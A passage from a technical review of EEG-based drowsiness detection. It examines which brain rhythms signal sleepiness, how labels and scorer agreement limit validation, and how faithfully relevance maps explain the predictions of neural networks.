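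The timing also varies between people. *Tracking the Sleep Onset Process* describes a healthy volunteer whose alpha disappeared while they were still responding correctly to a task. Theta and delta didn't rise until about five minutes after alpha declined. During those minutes neither alpha nor theta was strong, so a detector that relies on either being high would have had no signal to detect. *Analysis of Electroencephalogram Parameters to Determine Human Drowsiness* (Eriņš and Markovičs, 2026) reports a different sequence, measured at a single forehead electrode in one volunteer. Alpha and beta became more dominant about 250 to 500 seconds before sleep, and delta and theta then replaced them. Two people are enough to show that one fixed sequence doesn't fit everybody, but not to show how common each pattern is.

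Even "alpha" may be too broad a category. *The impact of mental fatigue on brain activity* compared rest and task recordings and split the alpha band in two. In the rest recordings, one part rose at the front and sides of the head as people tired, while the other fell further back. In the task recordings, neither part changed clearly, but beta fell. The researchers did not correct for their many comparisons, so some of these differences may be due to chance. If the split is real, adding up the whole alpha band could hide both changes.

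### Alpha spindles and theta bursts

Drowsy rhythms often come and go within seconds. An alpha spindle, for example, is a short run of alpha waves that typically swells and fades within a second or two. Among the studies reviewed by Ghojazadeh and colleagues, one study of driving on real roads measured spindles, while most of the others measured power over longer stretches.

Whether alpha power appears to rise depends heavily on the length of the stretch it is averaged over. Suppose a one-second spindle triples the size of the alpha waves, which raises their power ninefold. Alpha power is then 3.7 times its normal level when averaged over three seconds, but only 13% above normal when averaged over a minute, which is easy to miss. If one researcher averages over seconds and another over minutes, they could disagree about whether alpha rose in the same drowsy driver.

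Theta also comes in bursts. The thesis *EEG theta oscillations during sleep deprivation* describes recordings, made with many electrodes, of young adults who stayed awake and did various tasks. Theta could appear across much of the brain, but its sources depended on the task, and most of it came from areas not critical to that task. The waves also grew larger with time awake, independently of how often bursts occurred. Average theta power combines the size of the waves with how often the bursts occur.

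These results make it risky to expect theta at one particular electrode. A burst of theta is also ambiguous. *Let Complexity Bring Clarity*, an article on measuring cognitive load, notes that theta over the middle of the forehead often rises with mental load, and that theta also rises with fatigue and sleepiness. A driver concentrating on a difficult junction may therefore produce some of the same activity as one who is nodding off. If the training data contain only easy, monotonous roads, a network can fit them without learning to tell the two apart.

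### What counts as drowsy

The expected bands also depend on how recordings are labelled as drowsy. The driving data described earlier use reaction time, which measures performance. By that measure, the volunteer who kept responding correctly without alpha would count as alert, while a sleep scorer who followed the loss of alpha would have begun to mark sleep. A network trained on the behavioural labels should therefore learn to classify such low-alpha stretches as alert, and one trained on the scorer's labels should learn to classify them as sleep.

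The share of time with eyes closed is closer to the common picture of a sleepy driver. But closing the eyes strengthens alpha at the back of the head even in somebody who is wide awake, so this measure builds in a link with alpha whether or not alpha tracks sleepiness. *BLINKER*, a paper on a program that extracts blinks from EEG, cites work on a related measure, the ratio of a blink's size to its closing speed. The ratio averaged about 0.04 seconds in alert people and about 0.07 seconds in sleep-deprived people. The higher average came from periods of normal blinking mixed with periods of very long blinks, so a label that marks the whole session as drowsy would include many stretches of normal blinking.

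Self-ratings are the most direct way to find out how sleepy people feel. The most common is the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people pick a number between very alert and very sleepy. *Validation of the Karolinska sleepiness scale against performance and EEG variables* (Kaida, Takahashi and colleagues, 2006) compared the ratings of 16 women with their reaction-time performance and their alpha and theta power, in eight sessions a day for three days. People can't give a rating every three seconds, so one number has to represent minutes of EEG that may contain both alert and drowsy moments.

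Studies that rely on self-ratings do not always link sleepiness most closely to theta and alpha. In their recordings of ten volunteers, Eriņš and Markovičs found the closest links for alpha and beta. *Psychophysiology of Monotonous Driving, Fatigue and Sleepiness in Train and Non-Professional Drivers* tested 63 train drivers and 30 other people and found that higher fatigue and sleepiness scores went with less theta, alpha and beta, although theta usually increases with sleepiness. One possible reason is that some of the study's questionnaires ask how people generally sleep or how easily they doze off, rather than how sleepy they are at the wheel.

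Sleep-stage scorers use the EEG itself to label every 30 seconds of recording. In people with a clear alpha rhythm, the rule for N1, the lightest stage of sleep, requires alpha to fill less than half of the 30 seconds. A network trained on these labels has to learn that losing alpha means sleep, while one trained on the Karolinska Drowsiness Scale has to learn that alpha means drowsiness. Both could put 40% of their relevance in alpha, with opposite signs. In both cases, the match with expectation is partly circular, because the experts used the expected bands to write the labels.

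No measure of drowsiness can simply replace another. In *Driver Sleepiness Assessed by Electroencephalography*, Golz, Sommer and Krajewski applied several kinds of EEG analysis to one set of overnight driving simulations. Ten young adults each drove for seven 40-minute periods, 16 to 22 hours after they had last slept. The EEG measures correlated moderately with one subjective and one objective measure of drowsiness, and every EEG measure varied widely between people. The drivers were short of sleep, so mild sleepiness is unlikely to explain these results.

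### How far scorers agree

If experts define the labels, their disagreements limit how exact the standard can be. *Interrater reliability of sleep stage scoring* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) pooled 11 studies of manual sleep scoring. Overall, Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.76. It was 0.70 for wakefulness but only 0.24 for N1, the stage that matters most for a drowsiness detector. It was 0.57 for each of the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep and 0.69 for REM sleep.

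Other comparisons give somewhat higher figures for N1 but the same pattern. *Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity* reports a kappa between individual scorers of 0.32 for N1 and 0.80 for wakefulness in one dataset. *Multicentre sleep‐stage scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution project*, which used 50 recordings, reports 0.41 and 0.76. The rarity of N1 probably doesn't fully explain these low kappas. Kappa tends to be low for rare categories, and N1 usually takes up little of the night, but raw agreement in the Sleep Revolution project was also low. Where the majority chose N1, two scorers picked at random agreed only 51% of the time.

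Training is unlikely to remove the problem. *The American Academy of Sleep Medicine inter-scorer reliability program* (2013) covered more than 2,500 scorers, most with at least three years of experience. They matched the majority's choice 82.6% of the time overall and 63.0% for N1. They had particular trouble with the last 30 seconds of wakefulness before sleep, which is when a driver alarm would have to go off. People drift gradually from wakefulness into N1, but scorers have to choose a single stage.

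Scorers may also find one expected band easier to see than another. *Prospective evaluation of interrater agreement between EEG technologists and neurophysiologists* (Beuchat, Alloussi and colleagues, 2021) compared the two professions' readings of 1,528 hospital EEGs. The two groups agreed on the presence of an alpha rhythm in 88.5% of recordings and on abnormal slowing (unusually slow waves) in 77.1%. On a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, agreement was 0.79 for alpha and 0.58 for slowing. The comparison is only suggestive, because a sick patient's slow waves differ from a healthy driver's theta and the readers differed in training. Still, it is a reason to measure theta numerically instead of asking a panel whether it looks raised.

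All these figures concern what experts see in a recording. A panel can't assume from them that its members also agree on which bands a network should use, so it has to check.

### How loose the expectation can be

Ma, Talento and colleagues (2025), in *FuzzCoh*, used the same driving data as Cui and colleagues but reached a different answer about the bands. They filtered the signals from 14 electrodes into five bands and measured, for each band, how activity in different regions of the head rose and fell together. They grouped the examples into two clusters by these patterns, without training a network to predict the labels. The clustering was "fuzzy", so an example could belong partly to each cluster, which suits a gradual change like falling asleep.

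They compared the clusters with the reaction-time labels to see which band best separated alert from drowsy states. Beta did best for five drivers, gamma for three, theta for two and alpha for one. The match with the labels ranged from 66% to 95%. The paper calls beta's success "consistent with neurophysiological findings", because beta is associated with alertness and active thinking, and it makes a similar case for gamma.

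Part of the literature supports that reading. Beta falls in most of the driving studies that report a change, and a link between regions can change without any change in power. However, the best-performing band changed for seven of the 11 drivers when the researchers used only each driver's best pair of regions. They also used the labels to choose the best settings, which makes small differences between bands hard to interpret. Muscle activity also reaches into both beta and gamma, so higher beta in alert people could come from their brains or their jaw muscles.

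*ERP Study of Mine Management System Warning Interface under Fatigue* reports that delta and theta rose after a tiring task while alpha and beta fell, and treats this as physiological confirmation that the participants were fatigued. The meta-analysis, however, found a large rise in alpha. The difference may be legitimate, since the study recorded participants at rest, when sleepier people often have less alpha. Each such justification may be reasonable on its own, but if experts accept alpha changes in either direction, as well as theta, beta and gamma, as signs of drowsiness, almost any network can pass their check.

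### Writing an expectation that can fail

A useful expectation specifies the people, the task, the measure of drowsiness and whether the eyes are open. It also specifies whether each band should be a sign of sleep or of alertness, because a band's share of relevance, such as alpha's, doesn't show which way the network uses it. An expectation for drivers with open eyes and labels based on reaction time could read as follows, again with invented numbers.

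- **Theta:** More theta raises the "drowsy" score in at least eight of ten new drivers. The effect appears at several electrodes and does not depend on one at the forehead, where mental effort could explain it.
- **Alpha:** More alpha at the back of the head raises the score while the eyes are open. In stretches just before sleep, a loss of alpha raises the score only if theta or slow eye movements increase as well.
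- **Beta and gamma:** Together they hold at most 15% of the relevance. A larger share for beta is acceptable only if it survives the removal of muscle activity, since a real fall in beta is a plausible sign of drowsiness.
- **Failure:** The model fails if theta has no effect or the wrong sign, or if its score follows alpha only when the eyes close.

Before researchers apply this expectation to a network, they should check whether theta and alpha differ between the alert and drowsy examples in their own data. If theta does not differ, they should not fault a network for not using it, and they need either a new expectation or better labels. They should run the check on drivers who are not in the later test, so that the expectation isn't fitted to the recordings used to test it.

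## What researchers found when they inspected drowsiness models

Cui and colleagues designed their network so that they could see what it had learned from the drivers' EEG. In their published examples, the network classified drivers as drowsy based on rhythms that specialists would expect, but as alert based on signals from muscle activity and shifting electrodes. Later work on the same recordings found similar results.

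### Which drivers and examples went in

The driving dataset contains 62 sessions from 27 people. Cui and colleagues discarded every session with fewer than 50 alert or 50 drowsy examples, then kept each person's most balanced remaining session, which left 11 people. In each session, they cut the larger class to the size of the smaller, keeping the examples with the shortest reaction times for "alert" or the longest for "drowsy". Driver 2's session had 363 alert examples and 66 drowsy ones, so they kept only the 66 alert examples with the shortest reaction times.

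Balancing the classes stops a network from gaining accuracy by guessing the more common one. But the selection also makes the task easier than detecting drowsiness in real driving, because it leaves out in-between states and people who stayed alert or drowsy for almost the whole session.

The accuracy of 73.22% is also slightly optimistic because the researchers picked the training length using the test drivers' own results. They trained the network on ten people and tested it on the eleventh, gave each person a turn as the test driver, and repeated everything ten times. They did this for every training length from 1 to 50 passes through the data, and 73.22% is the average at the best length, six passes. Choosing the best length made little difference, because accuracy settled above 71% with longer training.

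They also trained eight simpler classifiers on the relative power of four bands. The network significantly outperformed five of them, but not the best three. The network could in principle pick up details that band power misses, such as the shape of a spindle, but it is unclear from these results whether such details helped much on new drivers.

### From contributions to a coloured signal

The class activation map starts from M(j), the contribution of position *j* to the "drowsy" total, as derived in the background section. There are 384 readings but only 321 positions, so Cui and colleagues assign each contribution to the middle of the stretch that the filter covered. Reading *i* gets the value

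H(i) = max(0, M(i − 31)), for *i* from 32 to 352.

For the 63 readings at the two ends, the researchers interpolate linearly between zero and the nearest contribution. They then rescale H and use it to colour the signal.

Each coloured reading therefore represents the half second around it, which makes the map less precise than it looks. Because the map is rescaled, strong colour marks a stretch as strong only relative to the rest of the same example, so the evidence there could be overwhelming or weak.

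A subtler problem is that each map covers only one of the two totals, whereas the verdict depends on the difference between them:

p(drowsy) = 1 / (1 + exp(−D)), where D is the "drowsy" total minus the "alert" total.

If a burst of activity contributes 3 to the "drowsy" total and 4 to the "alert" total, the "drowsy" map will colour it as evidence of drowsiness, even though it made the model more likely to classify the signal as "alert". Training moves the two sets of weights in opposite directions, so this is probably uncommon. Researchers could rule it out by plotting the difference between the two maps.

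The map of one example also depends on the driver's other examples, because the network rescales its filter responses using all of the test driver's examples together. This rescaling removes some of the differences between people, and accuracy falls by about 6 percentage points without it. But the rescaling requires the whole session before the network can classify any part of it, so the network can't yet be used in a moving car, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge.

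The map doesn't show which frequency band the network used, so the researchers put a bar chart of relative power in four bands and a plot of the signals from all the electrodes beside it. The bar chart describes the recording, like map B in the background section, and would look the same for any network. The researchers recognised alpha from the shape of the highlighted stretch and concluded that the network used it. That inference is fairly safe when the stretch contains a textbook spindle and little else, but riskier when muscle activity overlaps with the spindle, because the map can't separate signals that occur at the same moment.

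### Expected rhythms for "drowsy", artefacts for "alert"

Cui and colleagues published maps of 12 examples.

| Label | Network's verdict | What the map highlights | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsy | Drowsy | Alpha spindles | 2 |
| Drowsy | Drowsy | Bursts of theta and delta | 2 |
| Alert | Alert | Fast activity from scalp muscles | 2 |
| Alert | Alert | Large, slow drifts | 2 |
| Drowsy | Alert | Beta waves, in one case alongside alpha | 2 |
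| Alert | Drowsy | Alpha spindles | 2 |

The first two rows fit the physiology well. Both spindles began towards the back of the head and spread forwards, one further and for longer than the other. The theta and delta bursts resemble the "drowsy bursts" that EEG textbooks describe.

The network based its "alert" classifications on quite different signals. In two examples it relied on short runs of fast waves, which the researchers attributed to tense scalp muscles after looking at the other electrodes. In the other two it relied on large, slow waves that appeared at all the electrodes at the same moment, so the researchers concluded that the sensors had probably shifted as the driver moved. On frequency alone, these waves would count as delta, which dominates deep sleep and would make no sense as a sign of alertness.

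A table of relevance by frequency band could have hidden this. The network counted slow (delta) activity towards "drowsy" when it came in bursts with theta, and towards "alert" when it came from a moving sensor. The table would combine the two and give delta a moderate share of relevance, without showing that the network used it in two unrelated ways. The map of relevance over time was more informative here, but only because someone could compare it with the other electrodes.

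The network used artefacts even though the researchers gave it a cleaned version of the data. The people who prepared that version had removed obvious eye blinks by hand, run software to remove eye and muscle artefacts, and filtered out frequencies below 1 Hz and above 50 Hz. A team's report that it cleaned its recordings is therefore weak evidence that its model ignores artefacts.

Muscle activity is the shortcut described in the background section, and it would fail with a drowsy driver who chews gum. Sensor drift is a similar shortcut. Awake people move more, which can cause drift, but a loose cap or a rough road could also cause it whatever the driver's state. Cui and colleagues did not measure how much of the network's accuracy depends on these artefacts, so removing them might reduce it a lot or hardly at all.

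### Wrong verdicts and doubtful labels

The four misclassified examples all come from driver 2, on whom the network scored 52.8%. The eight simpler classifiers did worse on this driver, with accuracies between 39% and 48%. That all eight scored below 50% suggests that this driver's rhythms changed in a different direction from other people's or that many of the labels were wrong, and not just that information was missing.

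In two of the four examples, the network classified a sample labelled "drowsy" as "alert". Both samples contained a lot of beta activity. One had no obvious sign of drowsiness at the back electrode. The other had alpha spindles towards the front and centre of the head, but they were weaker at the back. This suggests adding an electrode further forward. A list of errors without maps or multichannel recordings would not have suggested that remedy.

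In the other two, the label was "alert" but the network classified the driver as "drowsy" because of clear alpha spindles. Cui and colleagues thought that the map justified the network's classification and suspected that the labels were wrong. They suggested that the driver might have been in an early stage of drowsiness, or already drowsy but quick to respond by coincidence.

Coincidence is a weak explanation. An example counted as "alert" only if the average reaction time over the preceding 90 seconds was also short, so one lucky response was not enough. These examples also remained after the trimming, so they were among the 66 quickest of the driver's 363 alert examples. Early drowsiness is more plausible, since the volunteer described in the previous section kept responding correctly after losing alpha. But driver 2 may equally have been awake and relaxed, or have had more alpha than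 most people. If so, the labels were right and the network was wrong, even though the map makes its reason look sound.

Video of the driver's eyes could help decide between these explanations. Cui and colleagues suggest using the network's explanation map in labelling. That could help if the map only marks examples for a specialist to review without knowing the network's prediction. If the map changes labels directly, the network will score better because the labels have been changed to agree with it. Every alert driver with strong alpha will be labelled drowsy, and the network's accuracy will be weak evidence that it can detect drowsiness.

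The researchers who built the network also chose the examples and judged the maps. For correct predictions, they picked representative examples that the network had classified with high confidence. They reported the artefacts and looked for errors, so nothing suggests that they hid awkward cases, but they knew both the label and the network's prediction when they read each map.

### A second network on the same recordings

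*ID3RSNet*, published in January 2025, describes a more elaborate network trained on the same 11 sessions and the same electrode. Its attention mechanism works on features, the outputs of its 32 filters. For each feature *r* it computes a threshold

τ(r) = σ(r) × the average size of feature *r*,

where σ(r) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on all the features together. The network sets values smaller than the threshold to zero and moves the rest towards zero by the same amount. Attention here decides how much of each feature to discard as noise. It doesn't pick out moments or bands, so the designers needed a class activation map to see which stretches of the signal mattered.

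The network reached 77.16% on the balanced examples, against 73.80% for the network of Cui and colleagues when the *ID3RSNet* team retrained it. On a larger, untrimmed set of 2,952 examples from the same sessions, the figures were 74.72% and 72.44%. The newer network also did poorly on Driver 2, classifying 51% of this driver's untrimmed examples correctly, when labelling every example "alert" would have got 85% right. Because both networks misclassified much of this driver's alert EEG as drowsy, a quirk of the first network is unlikely to explain the errors. The result doesn't show whether the driver or the labels were unusual.

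The maps again highlighted alpha spindles and theta–delta bursts in drowsy examples, and fast beta activity and large, slow waves in alert ones. The researchers again attributed the slow waves to sensor drift or movement, and they thought the beta waves might come partly from muscles. Cui and colleagues found it interesting that a network used artefacts, but *ID3RSNet* counts muscle activity and movement among the strongest signs of wakefulness and presents the learned patterns as neurophysiologically reliable. If the experts had decided beforehand that artefacts were not acceptable evidence, the network would have failed their inspection on the same maps.

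The designers also compared the two networks on one alert example. The older network had relied on a single tall peak, possibly a blink or eye movement, and theirs had not. They took this as a sign that their network resists artefacts better. That may be true for blinks, but one example is weak evidence, and their network relied on drift in another.

The researchers also ran two numerical tests on 1,100 examples, drawn at random in equal numbers from each driver and class. In one test, they set the readings that the map ranked highest to zero and recorded how far the network's confidence fell. In the other, they disturbed the signal slightly and measured how much the map changed. The newer network's maps did better than the older network's on both tests. However, because the maps describe different networks, a faster fall in confidence may mean that the newer map is better at finding the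 readings that matter, or that zeros in the input disrupt the newer network more. Neither test shows whether muscle activity is an acceptable reason for a classification.

A network with a different design picked up the same artefacts, so they are probably a feature of these recordings rather than of one network. Both networks learned from the same 11 people, so their agreement on spindles and theta bursts does not amount to two independent confirmations.

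### Testing bands across a whole dataset

Computing statistics over all examples avoids having to choose a few. Yip, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Temporal Dynamics Modeling for EEG-based Driving Fatigue Recognition*, tested the EEG bands this way on another driving dataset. It contains simulator drives of about two hours each, cut into 20,355 eight-second segments. The study measured fatigue by PERCLOS, the percentage of eyelid closure.

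Their network begins by computing the change from each reading to the next, x(t) − x(t−1), and separating rises from falls. For the band analysis, the researchers measured the energy of these changes in each band and related it to eyelid closure. They first pooled all the stretches in the model

eyelid closure = a + b × band energy + the driver's own baseline + error,

and then computed a separate correlation for each driver.

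| Band | Pooled slope *b* | Average correlation per driver | Drivers with positive / negative correlation | p-value across drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | +0.086 | +0.10 | 10 / 11 | 0.30 |
| Theta | +0.311 | +0.35 | 19 / 2 | <0.001 |
| Alpha | +0.208 | +0.32 | 21 / 0 | <0.001 |
| Beta | −0.075 | −0.06 | 8 / 13 | 0.17 |

All four slopes in the pooled model were significant (p < 0.001), but that result alone could mislead a reader into treating delta as a sign of fatigue. Delta rose with eyelid closure in 10 drivers and fell in 11. The average correlation was positive because a few drivers had strong correlations, up to 0.62, while the median was almost exactly zero.

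The pooled model does not show this because it gives each driver a separate baseline but assumes the same slope for everyone. It also treats hundreds of neighbouring stretches from one drive as independent evidence, though eyelid closure probably changes little from one eight-second stretch to the next. The p-value for delta is therefore far too small to guide predictions about a new driver. A network trained on the pooled stretches could learn to use delta and become more accurate on some drivers but less accurate on others.

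Theta and alpha hold up much better. The data do not show which of them is the better sign, since the difference between their correlations was nowhere near significant. Alpha had the more consistent direction, rising with eyelid closure in all 21 drivers, but closing the eyes raises alpha even in people who are wide awake. Some of that consistency may come from the eyelids alone. Theta has no such obvious link with the label, which makes its 19 drivers out of 21 more persuasive than alpha's clean sweep. (The paper describes 23 drivers, but its results for individual drivers cover 21.)

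The measure also differs from ordinary band power because taking differences strengthens fast waves relative to slow ones. At this dataset's 200 readings a second, differencing multiplies the size of a wave with frequency *f* by 2 sin(πf/200). A 4 Hz wave therefore contributes about 64 times as much energy as an equally large 0.5 Hz wave. The delta row mostly describes the top of the delta band, next to theta, so ordinary delta power might behave differently.

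More fundamentally, none of these figures describes the network. The step that computes the changes has no trainable parameters, so its output would be the same before training, after training or with scrambled labels. Yip and colleagues showed that theta and alpha carry information about eyelid closure in these recordings, which is the preliminary check recommended in the previous section. Few teams do it so thoroughly. But the table would be identical even if the network had ignored both bands. To find out what the network used, they would have to remove each band and rerun the network, or trace its outputs back to the frequencies.

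The network's lower accuracy on new drivers is another reason for caution. It classified stretches into three levels of fatigue with 81.89% accuracy when it had trained on other stretches from the same drivers, but with 55.55% accuracy on new drivers. Always choosing the most common level would have been right about 44% of the time. The band statistics may help explain the drop. The links between theta, alpha and eyelid closure existed only within each driver, and people with more theta than others did not have their eyes closed more. Even a dependable band may therefore be hard to interpret without a new driver's normal level for comparison.

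### Attention weights and sleep-scoring rules

None of these drowsiness studies compared actual attention weights with expert knowledge. *NeuroSleepNet* (Dip, Motin and colleagues, 2025) did so for sleep staging, a related task. Its transformer classifies 30-second segments of EEG as wakefulness, REM sleep or one of three stages of non-REM sleep. It classified 86.1% of segments correctly on the paper's main dataset, but did much worse on N1, the non-REM stage closest to drowsiness, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 48.5 out of 100.

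The researchers compared the model's attention weights with the rules human scorers use. For N2, the stage after N1, scorers look for sleep spindles, which are bursts at 11 to 16 Hz lasting 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and K-complexes, in which a sharp negative wave is followed by a slower positive one. The attention was concentrated on a spindle in one N2 segment, on a K-complex in another, and on rapid eye movements in two segments of REM sleep.

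The match can only be approximate in time. A segment has 3,000 readings, but the network reduces them to 20 pieces before it computes attention weights. Each piece represents about 1.4 seconds, which is roughly the length of a long spindle and several times the length of a rapid eye movement. Each piece also mixes all the frequencies that remain after filtering, so the weights can't show which band mattered. The network has two layers with four sets of attention weights each, so any single picture of its attention either shows only some of the eight sets or combines them.

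The two N1 segments show a more serious weakness in the comparison. The network classified one correctly, with attention spread widely over the segment. Dip and colleagues considered this reasonable because N1 lacks a single clear marker. The network mistook the other for N2, with attention concentrated on a wave that looked somewhat like a K-complex, and they took this as the explanation of the error. Each reading is sensible, but together they leave almost nothing that would count against the network. Attention concentrated on a marker agrees with the rules, as does diffuse attention when there is no marker, and attention concentrated in the wrong place explains a mistake.

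All six segments came from one person, whose recordings were not in the training data. The researchers left out wakefulness and deep sleep because simpler methods identify them easily, though a shortcut could also be enough for a network to identify an easy stage. Human scorers had used spindles and K-complexes to label N2, so a network that reproduces their labels has to use those markers or something correlated with them.

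The misclassified segment could be used to test the attention weights. If the false K-complex caused the error, replacing that stretch with ordinary N1 activity should change the model's classification from N2 to N1. If the classification stays at N2, the attention weights highlighted the wrong cause.

### Models built around the expected bands

Researchers often build domain knowledge into a model before training it, which can improve accuracy when data is scarce. However, it also makes a later match with the same knowledge weaker evidence that the model can be trusted. The earlier examples of restricted electrodes and filtered-out beta were extreme cases, because the models couldn't use the excluded signals at all.

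The simpler classifiers of Cui and colleagues are a milder case. They received only the relative power of delta, theta, alpha and beta, so they could have relied on beta and disappointed an expert, but they could not use the timing or shape of anything in the signal. Inspecting them could have shown "high delta" for an alert driver without any hint that a moving sensor was the cause.

Even a network that receives the raw signal can have its designers' expectations built into it. *ID3RSNet* uses the electrode at the back of the head because earlier work had found that theta and alpha power there separated drowsy from alert recordings well. Alpha is also strongest there. With a forehead electrode, the network might have found fewer spindles and more eye movements. Cui and colleagues likewise chose a final averaging step partly because it can detect a brief pattern, such as an alpha spindle,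 wherever it occurs. These were good design decisions, but they made the maps more likely to show spindles.

The same caution applies when researchers use a map to choose electrodes, as in the channel-selection framework mentioned in the background section. A new map made after retraining on the chosen electrodes can't confirm that they chose well.

Researchers can measure how much of a match is built into a model's design by retraining the model on scrambled labels. In an invented example, a model designed around the expected bands puts 75% of its relevance in theta and alpha after training on the real labels, and 70% after training on scrambled ones. Only 5 points of the match then come from what the model learned about drowsiness. If the scrambled version instead puts 35% there, the real labels account for 40 points and the match is much more informative. The comparison requires one extra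 round of training, or preferably several, because the result with scrambled labels will vary from run to run.

### How much a dozen maps can establish

A single map can expose a fault. If a faithful map clearly shows sensor drift pushing a classification to "alert", it proves that the network sometimes treats drift as a sign of alertness, even if many other maps correctly highlight sleep spindles.

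Showing that a fault is rare takes far more examples than showing that it exists. If a researcher inspected 12 randomly chosen examples and found no reliance on drift, the network could still rely on drift in about 22% of all examples, because a random sample of 12 would miss a pattern that common about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The 12 examples that Cui and colleagues published weren't random, so they can't establish even a limit as loose as 22%. Four of the eight correct classifications relied on artefacts, but this doesn't show that half of all correct classifications do, because the researchers chose two examples of each pattern.

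Two specialists could fix this with modest effort by sorting the highlighted stretches of 200 random examples into spindles, theta bursts, muscle activity, drift and anything else, then counting each type. They would work without seeing the label or the model's prediction. If 60 of the 200 were muscle activity or drift, the share across all examples would probably lie between 24% and 37%. The specialists' disagreements would also show how often a highlighted stretch has no obvious interpretation, which a selection of representative examples leaves out.

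Maps are also useful for suggesting hypotheses, provided that somebody tests them. To test the suspicion about muscle activity, researchers could take drowsy examples that the network classifies correctly, add muscle activity recorded from other people, and count how many classifications change to "alert". If few change, the artefacts in the maps matter little in practice. If many change, the detector is likely to miss drowsy drivers who clench their jaws, even if its other maps show many alpha spindles.

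## Tests of whether the maps reflect the model

A relevance map can help people judge a drowsiness network only if it is faithful, meaning that it shows which parts of the signal the network relies on. Nobody knows the correct map for a network trained on real EEG, so researchers test maps indirectly. They train networks on signals whose relevant features are known, randomize a network's learned weights, delete the parts of the signal that the map marks, or compare maps from several methods on one network. All of these tests are better at detecting unfaithful maps than at confirming that a map is faithful.

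### Signals with a planted answer

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal simulated one-second EEG recordings from 62 electrodes so that they would know what information a network had to use. In a timing task, four classes of brief waves differed in when they occurred, whether they were positive or negative, or where they came from. In a frequency task, the classes were bursts at 3–8, 8–13, 14–30 and 30–58 Hz. In a location task, the signal came from the left or the right half of the brain. The researchers trained a separate network for each task at five noise levels and applied twelve map-making methods to each network.

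Several of the methods start from the gradient, which is how much the output changes per unit change in one reading. A saliency map shows the gradient, and input × gradient multiplies it by the reading. DeepLIFT compares the network's output for the recording with its output for a reference, here a recording of zeros, and divides the difference among the readings.

For the timing and frequency tasks, the researchers scored each map by the share of its relevance that fell on the planted signal. DeepLIFT scored highest on both, closely followed by input × gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation. Grad-CAM did poorly on timing because it uses the network's last convolutional layer, which has coarse time resolution. It was among the best at locating the signal on the scalp, though its accuracy dropped faster than that of other methods in the noisiest recordings.

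The frequency task did not test whether a map can identify a frequency band, because the score counted all relevance during the burst. A method that found the burst but confused theta with alpha could still get a perfect score. The task was also fairly easy, because each burst filled roughly half of the recording. A map that spread its relevance evenly would score about 0.5, and the researchers counted a method as sensitive if it averaged more than 0.55. The timing task was much harder, because the planted waves lasted only 50 to 100 milliseconds and an evenly spread map would score 0.1 or less.

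In *Time is Not Enough*, Chung, Jo and colleagues (2024) used artificial signals whose classes differed in known ways across both time and frequency. One class began with slow waves and ended with fast ones, another did the reverse, and a third had medium waves in the middle. A map over time alone would mark the beginning and end for both of the first two classes without showing how they differ. Their framework, SpectralX, divides a signal into small blocks of time and frequency, alters random blocks, converts the result back into a signal and reruns the classifier. About 55% of the blocks their best method picked were correct, averaged over lists of different lengths, and it found about 49% of the correct blocks. These scores are modest for signals designed to be easy to classify.

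Chung and colleagues also compared the two kinds of map on nine real datasets, none of them EEG. Removing the most relevant block of time and frequency lowered the classifier's probability by 0.154 on average, against 0.147 for removing the most relevant stretch of time. This difference is much smaller than the variation between classifiers (standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.04). They point out that removing a stretch of time deletes every frequency in it, so a similar drop from a smaller change counts in favour of their approach. The maps over time and frequency also changed less with added noise, but the researchers added the noise differently for each kind of map. The results are a good reason to make maps that show frequency, which contain more information, but only weak evidence that these maps are more faithful.

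For band relevance, the closest test is still the one that Vielhaben and colleagues ran on artificial signals. A drowsiness team could run its own version by adding theta bursts to half of a set of alert recordings, training its network to find the bursts, and checking that theta receives the largest share of relevance. It would then do the same with beta. A method that fails on such simple signals is unfit for real ones, though one that passes could still fail on a network that combines several overlapping cues.

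### Scrambling what the network has learned

Researchers can test whether a map depends on the network at all by replacing the trained weights with random numbers and computing the map again. If the new map doesn't look very different, the original was mostly a picture of the recording, like map B in the background section. They can also retrain the network on scrambled labels and compare the maps. Adebayo and colleagues used both tests on image networks in *Sanity checks for saliency maps* and found that many popular methods failed.

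Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal repeated these tests on their simulated EEG. DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation, input × gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Deconvolution, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM++ and the saliency map, which was the most common method in the 33 EEG studies they had reviewed, failed because they produced similar maps before and after scrambling. Saliency maps had located the planted signal well in several of their other tests, possibly because the signal stood out enough from the background that even a network with random weights responded to it. Their accuracy therefore wasn't evidence that the trained network had used the signal.

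This test can only reject methods, because a map of random numbers, drawn afresh for every network, would pass perfectly. The researchers therefore recommended DeepLIFT or layer-wise relevance propagation for general use, because these methods did well on both the planted signals and the scrambling. They considered Grad-CAM a good alternative for finding locations on the scalp, as long as the network classifies well.

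### Deleting what the map marks

Deletion tests use real recordings. In 2023, Cui and colleagues compared seven methods on two networks and three datasets. The datasets covered imagined movements, reactions to a computer's mistakes, and the driving recordings described earlier, this time with 30 electrodes. The comparison used 3,000 examples in all and included random maps as a baseline.

They ran two tests. In the sensitivity test, they set a short stretch of one electrode's signal to zero, recorded how much the output changed, and repeated this 100 times at different places. If the map is faithful, the total relevance of a stretch should correlate with the change in output. In the deletion test, which *ID3RSNet* also used, they removed the most relevant readings 1% at a time.

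For input × gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, the median correlation in the sensitivity test ranged from 0.4 to almost 1, and deleting less than 10% of the data brought the probability below 0.2. For saliency maps, deconvolution and guided backpropagation, the median correlation was mostly around zero, and these methods usually did no better than random maps.

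A network that consists of a single weighted sum helps to explain the split. Deleting a reading *x* with weight *w*, by setting it to zero, lowers the output by *wx*. Input × gradient assigns the reading *wx*, while a saliency map assigns it *w*, whatever the reading. Cui and colleagues give this as a partial reason for their results, but it also means the tests favour methods that multiply by the input. Suppose a reading has a weight of 2 but happens to be zero in this recording. Deleting it changes nothing, so its saliency of 2 counts as an error, even though a slightly different reading would have changed the output. The deletion results alone are therefore weak grounds for rejecting saliency maps. The Houston scrambling tests, which involve no deletion, are much stronger evidence against them.

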